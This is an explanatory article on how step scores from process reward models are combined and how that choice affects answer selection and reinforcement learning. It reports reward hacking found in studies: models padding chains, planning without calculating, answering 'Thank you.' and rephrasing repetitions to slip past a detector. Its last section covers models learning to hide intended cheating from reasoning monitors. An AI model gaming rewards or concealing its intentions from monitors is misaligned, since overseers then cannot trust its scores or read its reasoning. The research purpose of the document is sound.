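A stricter combination rule, such as the minimum or the product, would catch two of the eight chains, because at least one step in each failed the check, which makes the combined score 0. In the other six, every step passed. Their mean, product, geometric mean, minimum and last score are all 1, so none of these rules can distinguish them from a flawless chain. The check could not detect mistakes in setting up the problem or in extracting the final answer.

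Emadi calls the result illustrative because the check was imperfect. The experiment also compared the share of correct steps with the correctness of the final answer, and did not test multiplying step scores. The result is better evidence that step scores can miss faults than that they should be multiplied.

### Published comparisons disagree, mostly by small amounts

Zhang and colleagues compared four rules for combining step scores from their bidirectional reward model, which reads each chain forwards and backwards. Across 54 set-ups with 8 to 128 candidate solutions per problem, the selected answer was correct on average 47.45% of the time with the mean, 47.34% with the minimum, 47.01% with the product and 45.88% with the maximum, which scores a chain by its best step.

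They still adopted the minimum, reasoning that a single error invalidates a proof. That is a reason to prefer the minimum for judging proofs, but their test counted right answers, and a chain can contain an error and still reach the right answer if the answer doesn't depend on the faulty step. The mean's lead of 0.11 percentage points is also too small to establish that it is better.

With the smallest of the three underlying models, even the maximum picked more right answers than the other rules among one generator's solutions, 36.65% against 36.19% for the mean. A rule that ignores low step scores can apparently do well if those scores are unreliable enough.

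*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares using the last step's score with using the product of all the step scores. For each problem, the reward model chose among eight solutions, and the table shows average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Last score | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.7% | 23.7% |
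| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.1% | 42.1% |

The researchers chose the last score for their other experiments on selecting solutions, but only one of the four differences is larger than 0.2 points. They conclude from earlier studies that the effect of the rule for combining scores depends on the reward model. They also note that Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the minimum and the product.

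Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, combined step scores in two ways. They trained a reward model on step labels that a language model produced by comparing each solution with a reference solution. To choose between solutions, they used the reward model's score for the last step, because recent work had reported better results with it than with the minimum or the product. To build training pairs for fine-tuning, they averaged the step labels. The preferred solution in each pair had to have a right answer and a higher average than the rejected one, whose answer was wrong.

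*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used the geometric mean for problems with diagrams and tables. Its step rewards run from −1 to 1. If a chain's claims about the image seem unreliable, the method moves the rewards of steps that depend on the image towards 0. It then rescales all rewards to run from about 0 to 1.

Suppose three steps each have a reward of 0.9, which becomes 0.95 after rescaling. If one step depends on an unreliable reading and its reward is cut to a tenth, the new reward of 0.09 rescales to about 0.55, and the geometric mean of the chain falls from 0.95 to 0.79. Wang and colleagues wanted a rule that responds to the size of the rewards so that such a correction could change which chain scores highest.

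The product and the geometric mean of the step scores both fall when one step scores low, but the product also penalizes a chain for each uncertain step. Ten steps at the neutral value of 0.5 have a product of about 0.001 and a geometric mean of 0.5. The geometric mean is therefore a sensible choice if 0.5 means "unclear" and not "wrong half of the time".

### What happens when a step goes missing

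Deleting any step that scored below 1 raises a chain's product if the other scores stay the same. Deleting a weak step can also raise the geometric mean and the minimum. In the long chain, deleting one step raises the product from 0.60 to 0.63 and leaves the geometric mean, the minimum and the last score unchanged. In the short chain, deleting the weak middle step raises the product from 0.69 to 0.98, the geometric mean from 0.88 to 0.99, and the minimum from 0.70 to 0.99.

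A good reward model might score the later steps lower because of the gap. If the final step of the shortened chain fell from 0.99 to 0.60, the product would be 0.59 and the deletion would no longer raise the chain's score. Whether deleting a step raises the score therefore depends on the reward model as well as the rule.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured the combined effect. For each problem from GSM8K or MATH-500, the test starts with 32 solutions written by the same language model. It copies one solution and deletes a step that the argument needs from the copy, keeping the final answer. The shortened copy gets new step scores and replaces one of the other solutions. The test then checks whether the rule picks a different solution than before.

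Seven reward models and two sets of problems gave 14 comparisons between the product and the geometric mean. In all 14, the choice changed more often under the product, by an average of 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9). Eleven of these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The choice also changed more often under the product than under the minimum, by 10.1 points, and the last score, by 12.7 points.

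Some choices could have changed only because the shortened copy had replaced the previous winner. Zheng excluded those cases and still found an average difference of 9.9 points between the product and the geometric mean. In the remaining cases, every change was a switch to the solution with the missing step.

| Reward model and problems | Switches under the product | Switches under the geometric mean |
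|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-1.8B, GSM8K | 32.0% | 4.3% |
| Skywork-7B, GSM8K | 22.8% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd, MATH-500 | 16.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The effect is large for some reward models and small for others. The Qwen results matter because Qwen's developers used the product in their published evaluation, with eight solutions per problem, but neither Qwen difference is significant in an exact test (*p* = 0.06 and 0.07). The largest effect comes from InternLM2-1.8B, which Zheng adapted to score steps although it was not built to do so.

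The reward models' scores did reflect some gaps. In a separate comparison, deleting a necessary step raised the product of a solution's step scores less often than deleting a redundant one, for every reward model and both sets of problems. However, the two kinds of deletion came from different questions, so other differences between those questions may explain part of this result.

Without any deletions, changing the rule had no detectable effect on Qwen's accuracy. Both rules picked 447 right answers out of 500 on GSM8K, and on MATH-500 the product picked 372 and the geometric mean 369. The two rules chose different solutions for 216 of the MATH-500 problems, but both solutions had the right answer in 149 of those cases, so scoring only the answers would hide most of the disagreements.

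It is less clear whether the disagreements between the rules matter. Reviewers compared the chosen solutions in 200 cases where the rules had disagreed after a deletion. A majority preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 cases, had no preference in 84, and preferred the product's choice in one. In a separate set of 420 comparisons without deletions, a majority had no preference in 374. The product's weakness therefore appears mainly when a damaged solution has been added to the candidates. Zheng also withdrew an earlier claim that three experts had independently replicated the human results, because their completed workbooks were identical.

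### What do the scores mean?

Rules for combining step scores are hard to compare in general because different reward models' scores estimate different things. A rule that is correct for one kind of score can count the same doubt several times when applied to another.

| What each step's score estimates | Rule that fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| chance that the step is right, if the earlier ones are | product | chance that no step is wrong |
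| chance that every step so far is right | last score | chance that no step is wrong |
| chance of eventually reaching the right answer | last score | chance that the answer is right |
| change in the chance of reaching the right answer | sum | total change since the start |

If the short chain's scores of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99 have the first meaning, their product, 0.69, is the probability that the chain contains no error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* defines the probability of an error-free chain in the same way.

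A reward model that scores whole prefixes would give the same chain 0.99, 0.69 and 0.69. The last score is already the probability that all the steps are right. It is also the minimum, because adding a step can't raise that probability. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.47, which counts the doubt about the second step twice.

The near tie between the last score and the product in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* may have a related explanation. The product has the meaning just described, but the paper also instructs the model to count every step after an error as incorrect. A model that followed this instruction would give a low last score to any chain with an error, so both rules would reject roughly the same chains.

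In *SPARE*, the last step usually contains the final answer, and its label depends on a comparison with the reference solution. The last step's score is therefore probably close to a prediction of whether the answer is right, even though each label is supposed to describe a single step.

When step scores estimate the chance of eventual success, ranking chains by their minimum score can reject the better chain. Suppose one chain tries an unusual method that the policy rarely completes, and its prefixes score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Another follows a familiar method and scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0.35. Ranking by the minimum selects the familiar method, because its lowest score is 0.35 and the other's is 0.1. Ranking by the last score selects the unusual method, which is now much more likely to have the right answer. The early 0.1 reflected how hard the remaining work was for the policy, and the chain has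 since completed that work.

Zhang and colleagues trained with labels from sampled continuations, so their scores are closer to this kind than to judgements of whether each step is valid. They did not include the last score in their comparison.

Multiplying the scores also requires them to be accurate as probabilities, while taking the minimum or the last score only requires them to be in the right order. Suppose the reward model scores good steps too low, giving 0.95 where it should give 0.99 and 0.99 where it should give 0.995. With the corrected scores, the long chain's product is 0.90 and the short chain's is still 0.69, so the product now selects the long chain. The minimum and the last score select the same chains as before because the correction doesn't change the order of the scores.

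Taking the minimum step score penalises longer chains when the scores are noisy, though not when they are perfect. If a reward model wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, a flawless chain of three steps has about a 6% chance of containing a low score, and a flawless chain of 50 steps has about a 64% chance. Averaging reduces this noise, which could be one reason why the mean can compete with the minimum even on problems where one error can ruin a solution.

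### Learning with rules other than the sum

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a sum of rewards because a sum can be calculated one step at a time. The value of a chain from any point is the next reward plus the value of the rest, a relation called a Bellman equation. Many learning algorithms use it to update their estimates before the chain is finished.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) shows that rules other than the sum also have this property. The paper derives Bellman equations for rules that can be computed recursively, including a discounted maximum and the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average reward by how much the rewards vary. A trainer can then change the goal by changing the rule, without changing the rewards. The method works with standard algorithms that learn values, including those that also train a policy.

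The rules for scoring chains can be built up in the same way. The product rule multiplies the next score by the product of the rest. The minimum rule takes the smaller of the next score and the minimum of the rest. The mean rule keeps a running total and a count, then divides the total by the count at the end.

When later step scores are uncertain, the expected minimum is harder to compute than the expected product. Suppose a step scores 0.6 and the next will score either 0.2 or 1.0 with equal probability. The minimum of the chain will be either 0.2 or 0.6, for an average of 0.4. An algorithm that first averaged the next step's possible scores would get 0.6, and would then overestimate the expected minimum as 0.6. Averaging first works for the product, because the average of 0.6 × 0.2 and 0.6 × 1.0 equals 0.6 times the average score.

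One way to turn the minimum into a sum of step rewards is to keep track of the lowest score so far and reward each step by how much it changes that number. Starting from 1, the three steps of the short chain get −0.01, −0.29 and 0, and adding these to 1 gives the minimum, 0.70. However, each step's reward depends on the scores of earlier steps. The first and third steps both scored 0.99, but the first gets −0.01 and the third gets 0, because the lowest score had already fallen to 0.70.

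## What happens when a model is trained on the sum of its step rewards?

A model trained on the sum of its step rewards can learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem. In the clearest experiment, training on the sum collapsed after 25 updates, while training on the lowest step score with the same reward model stayed stable for over 200. When reward models are used only to choose among finished chains, changing how the step scores are combined usually changes accuracy by about a percentage point or less.

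### Why training differs from ranking

In best-of-N selection, the reward model scores chains that already exist, so a scoring mistake does harm only if one of the N chains benefits from it. In training, the policy writes new chains after every update, and whatever raised the score last time becomes more probable. If the reward model overrates some kind of step, that kind becomes common, and scores rise even though the answers don't improve.

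When step rewards are summed, a model can raise its score by adding steps. Suppose a chain has five steps, of which four score 0.9 and one, which contains an error, scores 0.2. Correcting the error can add at most 0.8 to the total. A true but useless remark that scores 0.9 adds 0.9, and the model can write any number of these.

Discounting later rewards limits the total, but adding steps still increases it. With a discount factor of 0.9, steps that each score 0.9 total about 3.7 after five steps and approach 9 as more are added. Subtracting the average score of a group of chains doesn't remove the incentive to add steps either, because the longer chains will score above average.

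### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that researchers often rank chains by their lowest step score but train on the sum. Their method, PURE, trains on the minimum as well. It changes the return of each step, the number that determines how much more or less probable the step becomes. Under a sum, a step's return is the total reward from that step onwards. In PURE, if the worst step is at position w, the return at step t is

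the lowest reward from t onwards, if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Steps before the worst one are also penalized because they led the model to it. Later steps receive no reward or penalty because they cannot change the minimum.

To avoid rewriting the software that adds up rewards, Cheng and colleagues transform the rewards first. Each reward rᵢ becomes

rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)).

The fraction is a weight. The weights of all the steps add up to 1, and the step with the lowest reward gets the largest weight. As T approaches 0, the worst step keeps nearly its whole reward and the other rewards approach 0, so the sum of the transformed rewards approaches the minimum. Training still maximises a sum, despite the paper's title, but each step's reward now depends on the scores of all the other steps, including later ones.

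The paper illustrates the difference with a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. In this example, incorrect steps have negative rewards.

| Step | Reward | Return under the sum | Return under the exact minimum | Return after the transform, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
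| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

When the model is trained on the sum of its step rewards, this failed solution makes planning much more probable and calculating less probable. A model that follows these incentives will plan and never calculate. After the transform, every step becomes less probable, as it would if the trainer had checked only the final answer, and the first error's probability falls the most.

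The exact minimum gives the sound first step the same return as the worst mistake, so most of the detail in the step scores is lost. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1 in training, which makes the total for this chain about −0.66, close to the minimum of −0.70.

Using the lowest step reward as the return, instead of the sum, keeps returns within a fixed range. If step rewards run from −1 to 1, the sum over nine steps can be anything from −9 to 9, and the range widens as chains get longer. The minimum stays between −1 and 1 however long the chain is.

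### Three base models and three kinds of reward

Cheng and colleagues first trained a reward model on PRM800K. It scored an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of the best reward model reported with that benchmark, so it was a good scorer for its time. They then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, using three kinds of reward:

- process rewards alone
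- a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one
- process rewards on every problem, plus the answer reward on a random tenth of them

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. All the process rewards in it use the transform.

| Base model | Before training | Process rewards | Answer rewards | Process rewards and 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
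| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for process rewards with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%. Either way, process rewards roughly matched answer rewards without using any correct answers. They also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the updates. The reward model has to score every step, though, so 30% of the updates doesn't mean 30% of the computation.

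Adding checked answers gave the best average for all three models. The five-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than its size suggests, because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the lead over answer rewards is about 0.6 points. The other two models have smaller leads that depend less on one benchmark. All the scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which slightly inflates the results for every method.

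The difference from summation is much larger. When Cheng and colleagues summed the untransformed rewards, training collapsed at update 25, with or without the checked answers. By update 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored before training.

A lower T approximates the minimum more closely, but it did not always improve accuracy. In a shorter test with Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 42.8% with T = 0.01, 45.6% with T = 0.1 and 42.8% with T = 1. However, the five benchmark scores for T = 0.1 are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for process rewards alone. This test was supposed to include checked answers as well, so one set of scores may be mislabelled.

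### Three ways to score well without solving the problem

Cheng and colleagues found three kinds of reward hacking. In one, which summing the step rewards encourages, the model plans a solution without carrying it out. In an example they print, the model responds to a trigonometry problem with seven steps, each with a heading and a description of a useful identity or operation. The last step is to add the results together, but the model never substitutes a number or gives an answer.

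Another bad incentive came from the baseline, the typical score that trainers subtract to see whether a response did better than others. An early version subtracted the average step reward once for every step. If two chains each have a total reward of 0.7 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a chain of six steps scores 0.1 and a chain of one step scores 0.6. The software treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model learned to leave out blank lines and write its whole solution as one step. In the example, it calculates the length of a median in one unbroken block and gets √545, but the right answer is 30. Cheng and colleagues removed the incentive by averaging over the maximum response length instead of the number of steps.

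The last kind was the most common with process rewards alone. The model stopped attempting the problem and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. In one run, this happened at update 270, when the share of right answers dropped sharply while the learned reward kept rising. It eventually happened in every run that relied only on the reward model.

Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the design of the reward model, which scores each step from the text so far, so the score can't reflect whether the response ends there. The minimum probably contributes as well. An extra step can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so a response with one harmless line is hard to outscore. This gives the model an incentive to leave steps out, unlike the sum, which favors adding them. *StrictPRMBench* found a related weakness in ranking, where deleting a necessary step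 could raise a chain's score.

Checking a tenth of the answers was enough to keep the model attempting the problems, but training could still collapse. In a run with checked answers and doubled process rewards, some very long and repetitive responses began to pass the answer check at update 361, and training collapsed four updates later. Giving such responses a reward of 0 helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

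### A medical study of the mean and the minimum

A model trained on the mean of its step rewards can make up for a bad step by adding good ones. If one step scores 0.2 and four score 0.95, the mean is 0.80. Adding ten steps that score 0.99 raises the mean to 0.93, but the bad step remains and the minimum is still 0.2.

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice medical questions. They trained on the test questions themselves, but without the correct answers. An existing medical reward model scored each step, and they compared using the lowest score with using the mean as the reward for the whole chain.

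When the model was trained on the mean of its step rewards, the learned reward rose to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 percentage points below that of the untrained model. When it was trained on the minimum, the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points. The settings were otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that the choice between mean and minimum caused the difference, though only on one dataset. The study did not test the sum.

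Fan and colleagues also gave a reward of 0 to any response without a readable answer. They worried that the model might otherwise learn to write high-scoring reasoning that never reaches an answer, much as the models in PURE learned to write "Thank you."

The same reward model can instead select from chains written by an untrained model. Fan and colleagues compared this with training on the minimum, using 16 samples per question in both cases. The figures for selection come from the better of two methods, and all figures are averages over four datasets.

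| Model | Selection with the reward model | Training on the minimum, then majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.3% | 61.4% |

For all but the smallest model, training on the step scores did better than using them to choose among 16 chains. Fan and colleagues suggest that selection needs only one good chain among the 16, while training needs a policy that can learn to write good chains regularly. So training on step scores isn't always worse than ranking with them, even though it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the scores.

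### Experiments in which process rewards did not help

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small Qwen models on logic puzzles and word problems about restaurant prices. About half of the questions had too little information to answer, and the models were supposed to recognise this. When rewarded only for final answers, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every price question, which is right about half the time.

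Liu and colleagues report that none of the process rewards they tried worked on either kind of problem with any of the models. Process rewards ought to be useful in this situation, because they can distinguish between chains that all end in wrong answers. The researchers split chains into steps by sentences, by line breaks and by explicit tags. They tried separate rewards for the reasoning and the answer, and weighted combinations of the two. The step scores came from a language model, from rules that checked intermediate values, or from measures of the model's uncertainty.

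They give no figures for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how close any of them came to working. But their failure suggests that learned reward models are not the only problem, because a rule that compares an intermediate price with the correct one should make few mistakes. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of chains during training did help, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the price questions from 50% to 99.3%.

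In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) report a null result. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about computer-generated videos of colliding objects. Each reasoning step had to cite the relevant frames and draw a box around the relevant object. The model received an ordinary reward for right answers in the required format, and process rewards for accurate boxes, steps that the answer depended on, and steps that matched a reference chain in the right order.

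Accuracy was 0.867 with the process rewards and 0.870 without them. Giving each step its own share of the process reward at full weight produced the lowest accuracy, 0.842, and the policy drifted about ten times as far from its starting point. At a weight of 0.3, training was stable but accuracy was no better than with the other process rewards.

In one of Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's comparisons, changing only the random seed made almost as much difference as adding process rewards. In the first pair of runs, process rewards increased the average overlap between the model's boxes and the correct objects by 0.017 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.021). Two runs without process rewards but with different seeds differed by 0.015 (0.010 to 0.019). The intervals accounted for variation between questions but not between training runs, so they couldn't show whether process rewards caused the first increase.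 Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy had only two or three runs for their main comparison, and they warn that they can't rule out a small effect.

The same warning applies to small gains from process rewards in other studies. It matters less for the accuracy drop of more than nine points when step rewards were summed.

### Was it the rule, the scorer or the kind of reward?

These failures may occur because summing is the wrong way to combine step rewards, or because the reward model makes mistakes. A third possible explanation is that the scores measure whether each step is valid, while a sum should add up how much each step changes the value.

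A hypothetical scorer that never misjudges validity gives every valid step a score of 1 and every invalid step a score of 0. The table's last column instead adds up advantages for the earlier policy, which solves 12 × 15 − 30 with probability 0.74.

| Chain | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct steps, answer 150 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.26 |
| The same steps and five true remarks | 7 | 1 | 1 | +0.26 |
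| Five true remarks and no answer | 5 | 1 | 1 | −0.74 |
| Wrong multiplication, correct subtraction, answer 140 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.74 |
| The same faulty steps and five true remarks | 6 | 0.86 | 0 | −0.74 |

Adding up step rewards can rank five irrelevant remarks above a flawless solution, even when every step's validity is scored correctly. A better judge of validity would therefore not fix the problem. Using the lowest step reward instead removes the reward for padding, but a chain that never reaches an answer can still tie with the flawless solution.

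PURE provides direct evidence about the rule for combining scores, because it changed only that rule and kept the reward model the same. The early collapse came from adding up those particular scores. Advantages, however, are meant to be added, and inserting true remarks doesn't change their total. The problem is therefore a mismatch between the rule and the kind of reward, and a trainer could correct it by changing either one.

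None of these studies compared the minimum of validity scores with a sum of advantages for the same policy, so they can't show which correction is better. Using advantages would still require a reliable scorer, because a policy can exploit an estimated chance of success as well as a validity score unless someone checks the final answer.

The scorer clearly mattered in the later failures. After PURE replaced the sum, the model got its reward from responses that any competent judge would reject. A reward model that scored "Thank you." as a failure to answer would have prevented the model from getting reward that way.

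The null results fit none of the three explanations neatly. In the video study, two of the three process rewards were averages over steps, so the model couldn't raise them just by writing more. One of these was based on how much each step raised the chance of the right answer, which is close to a change in value. Perhaps the model had little left to gain, since its accuracy was already 0.851 before reinforcement learning.

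### What laboratories do

According to Cheng and colleagues, the early 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, listed process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, another model of that period, learned to reason from rewards that a program could check. PURE later showed that at least one cause of failure could be avoided in small models, so DeepSeek's experience does not show that process rewards fail in general.

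Another reason to be careful about scoring a model's reasoning is that the model could learn to evade the monitors that read it. On 29 September 2026, after a series of security incidents involving its AI agents, OpenAI published proposed practices for reinforcement learning that address this risk. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI proposes that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

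Suppose a model writes that it will cheat on a test, and then cheats. If a grader reads this and lowers the score, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses a similar example. A model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't, and OpenAI tests how well monitors can detect such behaviour during training and before release.

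The rule is not always easy to follow. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research examined the evidence that the accidental scoring did not damage monitoring, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

OpenAI's guideline conflicts with process supervision of the reasoning itself, because a process reward model has to read the steps it scores. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, considered process supervision the safer method. The newer concern is that a model trained this way may write reasoning that people endorse while doing something else.

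The guideline is one company's proposal and covers only reinforcement learning. A reward model could still rank finished chains without affecting the policy's training. A trainer could probably also ask for a proof as part of the answer and score the proof's steps, but not the reasoning that produced it.
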